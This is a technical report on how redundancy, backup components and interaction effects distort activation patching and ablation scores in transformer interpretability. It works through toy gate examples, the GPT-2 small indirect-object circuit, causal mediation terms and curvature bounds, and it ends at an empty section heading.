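# Redundancy and interaction effects in activation patching experiments

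## What does a patching experiment measure, and what would it mean for effects to add up?

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a neural network produce a particular answer. They run the network on one input, replace one internal part's output with that part's output on a different input, and measure how much the network's answer changes. The method is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, and is applied mostly to language models. Researchers usually test the parts one at a time. Whether the resulting scores predict the effect of changing several parts at once depends on how the parts connect.

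### Components and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each one into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP, a small network of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A label such as L9H6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero. In this report, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron.

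Components do not pass their outputs directly to one another. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each component reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any depth the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have written. If x is the stream entering a layer of GPT-2 small and h₁ to h₁₂ are its heads, then

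z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x′ = z + MLP(z)

and x′ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer a fixed matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every possible next token.

This addition suggests that contributions should be separable. If a head's output went directly to the logits and no other component used it, deleting the head would subtract a fixed amount regardless of what the other heads computed. Three operations prevent contributions from being separable in this way.

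The first is the softmax inside each attention head. A head weights the positions it reads from by multiplying the current position's query vector with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, then exponentiating the results and rescaling them to sum to one. Earlier components feed both queries and keys, so their contributions multiply. Because the weights sum to one, extra weight on one position reduces the weight on the others. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the attention weights of a one-layer model without MLPs are recorded and held fixed on a second run, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens (leaving normalisation aside).

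The second is normalisation. The model subtracts the mean of the stream vector and divides by a measure of its spread before each layer and again before the logits. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so changing one component scales the contributions of the others up or down.

The third is the nonlinearity in the MLPs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. GPT-2 uses GeLU, which stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and rises almost linearly for large positive ones. Two contributions that are each too small to activate a neuron can activate it together.

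### Patching and ablation

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is Rome. In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one. If the model now favours Paris, that component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The model recomputes everything downstream of the patch, so the measurement includes effects that travel through later components.

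Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, as here, is denoising. In noising, the researcher puts a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and looks for a drop in Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against treating the two as the same experiment in reverse, since denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

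Ablation is the broader term for removing a component's normal contribution, for instance by setting a head's output to zero. Noising is a kind of ablation that replaces the output with a value from another prompt. Zero is the simplest replacement and probably the worst. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier component's average output as a sort of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever stays constant.

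What the experiment measures therefore depends on the replacement value. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from an Italian version of the same phrase picks out components that represent the language, while patching it with activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark. A component that responds the same way to both prompts scores about zero, even if the model depends on it heavily.

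The usual outcome measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, for example Paris minus Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it because it corresponds, up to normalisation, to a direction in the residual stream, so a component that writes along that direction adds a fixed amount. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Effects that add up in logits will not add up in probabilities, so any claim about additivity applies only to a particular outcome measure. The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like a partial recovery.

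### The indirect object task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on redundancy comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical prompt, which begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model must supply the missing name, Mary. The rule is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

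To find out how the model does this, they worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven roles. (The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.)

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from the final word to Mary and copy that name to the output |
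| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | As a group, take over the copying after ablation of the name movers |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names as name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Read from the second John and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second John to the first and signal the repetition |
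| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Signal the same repetition by another route, attending from the second John to the word after the first |
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first John onto the word after it, where the induction heads pick it up |

The labels simplify what the heads do. Of the eight backups, only four closely resemble name movers; two copy both names equally, and the other two favour John or write against him. The search also covered only attention heads, with the MLPs running as normal, so the 26 heads don't fully explain how the model does the task.

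A set of components like this, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit if researchers hold it responsible for a behaviour. Researchers normally test a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how well the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, where no name repeats and the task has no answer. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

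That figure depends as much on the ablation as on the circuit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of 1.44 for the same 26 heads. They ablated the other heads with activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, and they treated each head as a whole, whereas Wang and colleagues had worked position by position. A small gap also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues got a gap of only 0.1 for a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers, but on their separate test of completeness, that circuit was easier to prove incomplete than the 26-head one.

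The method of corruption also matters when patching single heads. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time on this task, corrupting the second John by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to its vector. When they measured effects on probability, the swap identified one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while random noise identified none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model into states that don't occur on ordinary text, and they recommend the swap.

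### Removal effects, additivity and interaction

It helps now to forget the wiring and treat the model as a function from sets to numbers. Fix the prompts, the replacement values and the outcome measure. For any set S of components, let Y(S) be the average outcome with every component in S ablated, so that Y(∅) is the outcome of the intact model. The removal effect of S is the drop that its ablation causes:

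R(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S)

A noising sweep over GPT-2 small's heads measures R for 144 sets of one head each. Effects are additive if the removal effect of every set equals the sum of its members' separate removal effects. For two components A and B, the interaction is whatever additivity leaves over:

I(A, B) = R({A, B}) − R({A}) − R({B})

Suppose that ablating A lowers the logit difference by 0.2, ablating B lowers it by 0.3, and ablating both lowers it by 1.5. The interaction is +1.0. Mutual backups should produce positive values, because removing one component has little effect until the other is removed too. If ablating either component alone lowers the logit difference by 1.0, and ablating both also lowers it by 1.0, the interaction is −1.0, the pattern for components that must all work. The interaction is also the amount by which the effect of removing B changes once A is already gone. These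 interpretations assume that both components help with the task. When one of them hurts, as the negative name movers do, the sign needs more careful interpretation.

The sign convention for interactions varies across the literature. Some researchers start from a fully ablated model and score the components they restore. Restoring the second of two backups after the first then gains almost nothing, so their interaction is negative. With only two components, the two conventions give exactly opposite numbers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this report's sign for xINT, the interaction between components, but the opposite sign for INT, which relates one component to the rest of the model.

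For larger sets, they prove that the removal effect is the sum of the separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. The effects of three components can therefore fail to add up even when no two of them interact as a pair.

Heimersheim and Nanda offer the rule of thumb that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". This is reasonable for two components that write directly to the output, and it would hold exactly if nothing downstream read from either one and the normalisation factor stayed fixed. It becomes less reasonable the more components read from one another, even if every operation is linear. If B passes on part of what A wrote, ablating either one cuts the path from A through B. Adding the two scores therefore counts that path twice, while ablating both components cuts it only once.

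Additivity matters because of how studies use the scores. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, where researchers patch components one at a time to see which are involved, from confirmatory patching, where they patch many at once to check a proposed circuit. Researchers usually move from the first to the second. They rank components by their separate scores, keep the top of the list as the circuit and ablate the rest. If effects add up, the damage from ablating everything outside the circuit equals the sum of those components' scores, so keeping the highest scorers minimises the loss for a circuit of any given size. Without additivity, this is no longer guaranteed. For example, a faithfulness test of a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small ablates the other 118 heads together, and their separate scores need not predict the result.

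Measuring every set of heads directly is infeasible. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads have roughly 2 × 10⁴³. If effects were additive, the 144 single-head effects would be enough to calculate the effect of patching any set.

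## Why can patching one component at a time miss a component that matters?

Take a model with three components, a, b and c. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and the outcome is

y = 2 max(a, b) + c

The term max(a, b) equals 1 as long as at least one of a and b is on. With everything on, y = 3. Removing only a or only b doesn't change y, because the other is still on. Removing only c lowers y by 1. These individual effects sum to 1, but removing all three lowers y by 3.

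Denoising instead starts with everything off, so y = 0. Restoring a alone raises y by 2, b alone by 2, and c alone by 1. These gains sum to 5, but restoring all three raises y by only 3.

Both sums are off by the same 2 points. Removing one component at a time misses these points because either a or b always remains to supply them, while restoring one at a time counts them twice, once for a and once for b. Better measurement wouldn't correct either sum, because all six scores are already exact.

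The error matters when a researcher selects components by score. If they keep only the component with the largest removal effect, they keep c and ablate a and b, so y falls from 3 to 1. A greedy search does better. It goes through the components in order and permanently removes each one whose removal doesn't lower y. If it starts with a, it removes a, then finds that removing b as well would lower y by 2, and ends with b and c. That circuit keeps y at 3, so it passes a faithfulness test even though a is missing. If the search had started with b, it would have left out b instead.

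### What noising and denoising pick up

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a pair like a and b as an OR gate, because either one is enough, and contrast it with an AND gate, where both are needed. The table also shows three other patterns. A negative removal effect means removal raises y. Restoration effects are gains in y relative to the state with both components off.

| Pattern | y | Remove a; remove b | Remove both | Restore a; restore b | Interaction |
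|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | 1; 1 | 2 | 1; 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices (OR) | max(a, b) | 0; 0 | 1 | 1; 1 | +1 |
| Both needed (AND) | a × b | 1; 1 | 1 | 0; 0 | −1 |
| Opposite effects | a − b | 1; −1 | 0 | 1; −1 | 0 |
| Parity (XOR) | 1 if exactly one is on | −1; −1 | 0 | 1; 1 | +2 |

Noising one component at a time reveals neither member of an OR gate, while denoising reveals both. For an AND gate, noising reveals both members and denoising reveals neither. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates where one component depends on another earlier in the model, and OR gates where components work in parallel. The IOI circuit contains many AND-like dependencies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads that supply its signal, and found negative interactions in all 36 pairs, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

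An apparent OR or AND gate can also come from the outcome measure. Suppose two components each add 1 to the logit difference, but the researcher records only whether the model gets the answer right. The pair looks like an OR gate if a total of 1 is enough for a right answer and like an AND gate if it takes 2, even though the components contribute the same amounts in both cases. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory patching.

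When components a and b have opposite effects, patching each separately gives clear scores of 1 and −1. Patching a whole layer that contains both gives zero, so the layer patch misses them.

Parity is easy to detect on a single prompt, since switching either component always changes y, but averaging over prompts hides it. Suppose that a and b are each on in half the prompts, independently. The average outcome is then 1/2. Forcing a off makes y equal to b, which also averages 1/2, so removing a has zero average effect, as does removing b. Forcing both off brings y to 0, a joint effect of 1/2. Starting with both off and restoring either one to its normal values raises the average by 1/2. These effects are all half the corresponding values in the OR row.

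We therefore can't distinguish parity from redundancy using averaged scores unless we know how large the effects should be, but we can by looking at individual prompts, because under parity removing a raises y on some prompts and lowers it on others. The average effect also depends on how often the other component is on. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, calculates that the largest average effect of one XOR input is |1 − 2p|, where p is the probability that the other input is on. This is zero at p = 1/2 and nearly 1 when the other input is almost always on or off. In Jansma's decomposition, the same gate counts as fully synergistic at p = 1/2 and mostly redundant when p is near 0 or 1.

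### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by comparing two circuits made of edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. They built one circuit by noising and the other by denoising, with about the same number of edges in each. They classified an edge found only in the noising circuit as part of an AND gate, an edge found only in the denoising circuit as part of an OR gate, and an edge found in both as part of an ADDER, their name for a plain sum.

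Chen and colleagues then removed one or two randomly chosen edges into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Removing one OR edge did little. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one, and for ADDERs it did much more. The OR result partly follows from the labelling, since an edge is labelled OR only if noising failed to select it. The comparison between one edge and two is better evidence, because the labels don't directly determine how much more damage removing a second edge does. They also matched the edges to the roles in the published IOI circuit. The edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same role, and the edges into an AND gate came from components with different roles. This pattern is better evidence still, because the labelling procedure didn't use those roles.

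Their analysis also explains why the usual tests don't expose missing backups. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. A method that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard the other OR edges, and which one it keeps may depend on the search order or the random seed. Chen and colleagues found that circuits from repeated runs differed less when they combined noising with denoising. These circuits were about as faithful as the ones from noising alone, as expected if leaving out the extra OR edges has little effect on faithfulness.

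### Components that oppose each other

Neither an AND gate nor an OR gate describes a component that works against the right answer, such as the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. In the experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating one of them, L10H7, raised the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when the S-inhibition head L8H6 was already ablated. The interaction between L10H7 and L8H6 is therefore +0.63. Mutual backups would also produce a positive interaction, but neither of these heads can do the other's job. The interaction is positive because L10H7 does less harm once L8H6 is ablated, so a positive interaction on its own is not evidence of redundancy.

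An opposing component can also hide how much a helpful one contributes. Suppose a adds 1 to the outcome, and b reads a's output and writes −0.7 times that amount. The intact outcome is 0.3. Ablating a lowers the outcome by only 0.3, because it also removes b's negative contribution. A researcher who tracks b's contribution will see it rise from −0.7 to 0 when a is ablated, and may conclude that b compensated for the loss. The interaction is +0.7, although here too neither component backs up the other.

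Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair in language models works this way. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect. They weakened and then reversed this signal in steps, rather than only deleting it, and measured how much 81 later directions (individual neurons, or patterns in the weights) contributed at each step. If a direction is a backup that switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat up to some point and then jump. The contribution of a component that always opposes the signal, which they call a counterweight, should change in proportion to the signal.

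Ahmad and colleagues found a proportional response in 68 of the 81 components, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between reasonably well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). This is fairly good evidence against emergency switches among these components. It is weaker evidence of how common counterweights are in general, because they picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The intermediate doses also don't rule out some other smooth curve.

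### Overdetermination and preemption

The OR problem has an older counterpart in philosophy. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Ablation is nearly the same test, in which researchers remove a component and check whether the behaviour remains. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has therefore inherited the known failures of Lewis's test, two of which concern redundancy.

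An effect is overdetermined when several causes act together and each is sufficient to produce it. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the breaking doesn't depend on either individual throw. Components a and b in the opening example have this structure. Mueller suggests that it could arise in a network when two neurons each push a later neuron close to the level where its response flattens out. If one of them is already active, the other adds almost nothing.

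In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins, A and B, who both aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, does not fire. A caused the death, but if A had not fired, B would have. Mueller classifies the backup heads of GPT-2 as a case of preemption.

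Mueller argues that preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others then begin to matter. With overdetermination, there is no obvious place to start. Mueller also expects an ordinary ablation to find the component that acts first, but this holds only if the backup compensates imperfectly. If the backup is perfect, ablating either component alone leaves the outcome unchanged, just as in overdetermination. Heimersheim and Nanda think real backups usually compensate only partly, so the primary component would still be visible, but with a reduced score.

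Lewis's remedy for preemption was to look for a chain of dependences. The dictator's death depends on A's bullet in mid-flight, since by then B has already decided not to shoot, and the bullet depends on A's taking aim. No such chain leads back to B. The equivalent in a network would be to measure a component's effect on the next component, and so on to the output. This doesn't help with the two rocks, because even once they are in mid-air, the bottle's breaking depends on neither of them. Lewis thought people had no clear judgment about such cases that a theory of causation had to match.

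Using chains of dependence also introduces errors. Mueller repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so a chain links the boulder to the survival, even though the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. The boulder creates both the danger and the response that cancels it, much as component a above triggered the response that offset its own effect.

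Researchers know less about how common overdetermination is in language models than about how common redundancy is. They can remove many weights from a trained network with little loss in performance, which suggests plenty of spare capacity. But Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components with similar effects usually each add something measurable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more direct test of every subset of selected neuron groups in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative sets of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and replacement with values from other inputs also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so a conclusion about redundancy may hold for only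 one kind of ablation.

Mueller advises ablating active components and injecting activity into inactive ones, and counting a component as a cause if either changes the behaviour. This works for an OR gate, but it fails when the output y is 1 if at least two of three components are on, and 0 otherwise. Removing one component when all three are on leaves y at 1, and restoring one when all three are off leaves y at 0, so all six single-component scores are zero. Yet removing any two components lowers y from 1 to 0. Mueller accepts that some search over sets of components may be unavoidable.

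Whether single-site patching could miss an interaction this completely in a real network depends on how the network's components connect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses idealised pairs of sites. If the link between the two sites is affine (a linear map plus a constant), single-site patching can miss even a simple product of the two, but if the link goes through a softmax, it misses no polynomial term.

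### Splitting a joint effect into its terms

Once a researcher has measured sets of components, the joint effects can be split into parts that belong to particular sets. Let m(T) be the part that belongs to the set T as a whole and to none of its smaller subsets. The requirement is that the removal effect of any set equals the sum of m over all its non-empty subsets. For three components, writing R(ab) for the effect of removing a and b together, this means

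R(a) = m(a)

R(ab) = m(a) + m(b) + m(ab)

R(abc) = m(a) + m(b) + m(c) + m(ab) + m(ac) + m(bc) + m(abc)

with matching lines for the other single components and pairs. Solving from the smallest sets upwards gives

m(a) = R(a)

m(ab) = R(ab) − R(a) − R(b)

m(abc) = R(abc) − R(ab) − R(ac) − R(bc) + R(a) + R(b) + R(c)

The term for a pair is the interaction defined in the previous section. The signs in the last line come from inclusion and exclusion. R(abc) contains each single-component term once, but the three pair effects contain each of them twice. Subtracting the pair effects therefore takes away one copy too many, and the last three terms put it back. For a set of any size, the rule is

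m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) R(S), summed over all subsets S of T

where |T| is the number of components in T, and removing nothing has an effect of zero. These are the Möbius terms, and the interaction terms in the theorem of Vaidyanathan and colleagues are the ones for sets of two or more. Jansma traces the rule to a general theorem by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, which shows how to recover the individual terms from their running totals. Applied to the whole numbers, it reduces to the familiar fact that taking differences undoes taking sums.

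For y = 2 max(a, b) + c, the numbers are as follows.

| Set removed | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Möbius term m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-way term is 3 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 0. Only c alone and the pair a, b have nonzero terms, and they add up to the full loss of 3. *Faith-Shap* (2022) helps interpret such a result by describing any function of sets as a weighted sum of all-or-nothing functions, each of which is nonzero only when every member of a particular set is present. Here, a component counts as present when it has been removed. Removing c loses one point, and two more are lost only when a and b are both removed.

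If the researcher decomposes restoration gains instead, the terms for the same model are 2 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c and −2 for the pair. They still add up to 3, but four terms are now nonzero, and the pair's term has the opposite sign. For the arrangement that needs any two of three components, removal gives +1 for each pair and −2 for the trio. A negative three-way term like this mostly corrects for overlap among the pairs, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a separate mechanism.

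Möbius terms exist for any set of measurements, so finding them doesn't confirm anything about how a model works. They also don't determine how much of the 2 points to attribute to a and how much to b. Shapley values, covered in a later section, split the 2 points equally.

### When every patch flips the answer and no ablation does

Removal and restoration start from different runs, so we would expect their scores to differ. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even when both start from the same run. In Khemais's idealised network, the sign of a score s determines which of two branches of a conditional rule the network follows. The score is the sum of a fixed part and contributions from several components, which Khemais calls carriers. It is positive on input A and negative on input B.

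Patching a carrier replaces its contribution on B with its contribution on A, so s changes by the difference between the two. Ablating the carrier subtracts its contribution on B from s. If a carrier contributes little on B but a lot on A, patching it changes s much more than ablating it does. In general, the size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other.

Khemais gives a construction that works for two or more carriers. With three, the fixed part is 0.5 and each carrier contributes +1 on A and −0.5 on B, so s is 3.5 on A and −1 on B. Patching any one carrier into the B run adds 1.5, which raises s to +0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating any one carrier adds only 0.5, which leaves s at −0.5 and the decision unchanged.

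The theorem assumes that the carriers' contributions add, that deleting one carrier leaves the fixed part and the other carriers unchanged, and that the decision depends only on the sign of a linear readout, s. Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, but in this model the contributions to s add exactly, so the carriers do not interact in s. They look redundant only because the outcome is a yes-or-no decision. The patch has a stronger effect than the ablation because it inserts an opposing value instead of removing one. A researcher who recorded s itself would detect every carrier, because each ablation moves s by 0.5.

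Khemais also looked for the effect in small transformers trained on a synthetic recall task. In one of them, patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped the answer 85% of the time, but the model still answered 57% of the inputs correctly after the weights behind that output were ablated. The two methods therefore give different estimates of how much that MLP matters. This is milder than the theorem's extreme case, since it involves a single component and ablating it still broke a large share of the answers. The assumption that the rest of the network stays unchanged also held only in part. Across 39 ablations in networks trained on the same task, the idealised model predicted the network's answers less accurately when the removed components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

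## How much of a single component's score depends on the rest of the model?

When researchers noise one head, the rest of the model keeps running on the clean prompt. When they denoise it, the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. If a head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, both experiments would give the same score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference between the two scores is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. For some heads in the IOI circuit, this difference is several times larger than the noising score. Their argument uses mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that studies how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third.

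### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. The two effects add up to the total effect if all the relationships are linear, but may not otherwise.

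Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. If we also suppose that aspirin alone does nothing, the whole effect of treatment comes from the interaction between the drug and the aspirin.

Doctors can't measure all of this on one patient, because the same person can't be both treated and untreated. But a researcher can run a language model on the same prompt under any intervention, and Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The change of prompt corresponds to the drug, and a head or neuron corresponds to the aspirin. To study gender bias, they changed prompts such as "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how far this moved the model from "she" towards "he". They measured both the effect that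 passed through particular components and the effect that bypassed them.

### Four runs of the model

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the component. M(a) is the component's output on the clean prompt, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with that output patched in. Pairing each prompt with each of the outputs M(a) and M(a′) gives four runs.

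| Run | Rest of the model | Component M | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(a) |
| Noised | clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) |

Noising compares the first two runs and denoising the last two:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. Both are the gain from switching M from its corrupted output to its clean one. NIE is the gain when the rest of the model is clean, and PIE is the gain when the rest is corrupted. The interaction is the difference:

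INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT, which holds for any model because it is only algebra. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* already gives the same four terms for what epidemiologists call mediated interaction. For Pearl's patient, counting recovery as 1, the first run gives 1 and the other three give 0, so NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is 1.

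The total effect also includes a pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which is the gain from making everything except M clean. Adding the pieces gives

Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of heads in GPT-2 small roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. They showed that the effects would add up exactly if, on every prompt, switching the component had the same effect in the original context as in the altered one (INT = 0 in the notation used here).

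Vaidyanathan et al. use PIE for the quantity that Pearl and Vig et al. call the "natural indirect effect." The word "pure" can mislead, because which score is pure depends on which prompt is the baseline. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, denoising gives the pure effect and noising includes the interaction. With the clean prompt as the baseline, noising gives the pure effect and denoising includes the interaction, but INT stays the same. Both scores measure the component in a particular context, so neither isolates its own effect, and INT measures how much the choice of context matters.

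INT has the opposite sign to the interaction of removal effects. To see this, treat the rest of the model as a second component, B. Removing M alone has effect R({M}) = NIE. Removing B alone leaves the corrupted run with a clean M, so R({B}) = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)). Removing both gives the fully corrupted run, so R({M, B}) = Y(a) − Y(a′). Then

I(M, B) = R({M, B}) − R({M}) − R({B}) = −INT

A component that duplicates work done elsewhere has a negative INT, and one that needs the rest of the model has a positive INT.

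### The bypass around every component

Two influences can interact only if they meet somewhere. In a transformer, the influence of a component M always meets that of the rest of the model, because M's output is only one term in the residual stream. Just after M, the stream is h + r, where h is M's output and r is everything else. If M is a head, r is the stream that entered the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. If M is an MLP, r is the stream that entered the MLP. In both cases r reaches the later layers without passing through M, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this route the bypass.

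The later layers receive only the sum of r and h. With primes for corrupted values, this sum is r + h in the clean run, r + h′ in the noised run, r′ + h in the denoised run and r′ + h′ in the corrupted run. The later layers apply nonlinear operations to it, including softmaxes, normalisations and MLPs, so their response to h can depend on r. "The rest of the model" therefore includes heads that come after M. Their outputs can change when M is patched, and how they change depends on what arrived through the bypass.

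The earlier residual stream feeds both M and the route around it, so patching M alone can't separate their effects. The stream plays this role for every component. Causal-inference researchers call such a variable a recanting witness, and they already knew that it complicates the analysis of indirect effects.

### INT and the curvature of the later layers

Suppose the later layers squared a one-dimensional stream. The stream starts at 0, the component's change from corrupted to clean adds 1, and the bypass's change adds 3. Denoising the component raises the outcome from 0² to 1², so PIE is 1. Noising it lowers the outcome from 4² to 3², so NIE is 7. INT is 6, which is the second derivative of the square (2) times the two changes (1 and 3). If the later layers doubled the stream instead, PIE and NIE would both be 2 and INT would be 0.

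Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version. Let δ_M = h − h′ and δ_B = r − r′ be the changes in the component and the bypass, and let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the outcome. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The proof lets s run from 0 to 1 as the component moves from corrupted to clean, and t do the same for the bypass. PIE is the change in the outcome along s when t = 0, and NIE is the same change when t = 1. The two can differ only if the slope in s changes with t, which is what a mixed second derivative measures. Integrating that derivative over both variables gives INT.

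The formula also gives an upper limit:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

INT is therefore small if the component barely moves, if the bypass barely moves, or if the later layers are nearly affine over the range of those movements. It is exactly zero if Ψ is affine over that range, and more generally if the outcome is the sum of one term that depends only on the component's movement and another that depends only on the bypass's. Large movements don't guarantee a large INT, because the component and the bypass may move in directions that the later layers process separately.

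To test how INT depends on distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six heads from the IOI circuit and moved each one's output gradually towards its corrupted value. INT changed roughly linearly with distance, falling for L9H9 and rising for the S-inhibition head L8H6. The formula predicts a linear change if the average curvature stays about the same along the way.

Researchers often test interpretability methods on transformers whose workings are known in advance because a tool called Tracr compiles their weights from a human-written program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that INT is very small in these models. They attribute this to the models being piecewise affine, meaning that they behave like an affine function within each of many regions. INT vanishes if all four runs fall in the same region, but it can appear if they fall in different ones. Since interactions are so small in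 these models, a method's success at ranking their components is little evidence of how well it would handle interactions in a trained language model.

### How much the two rankings differ

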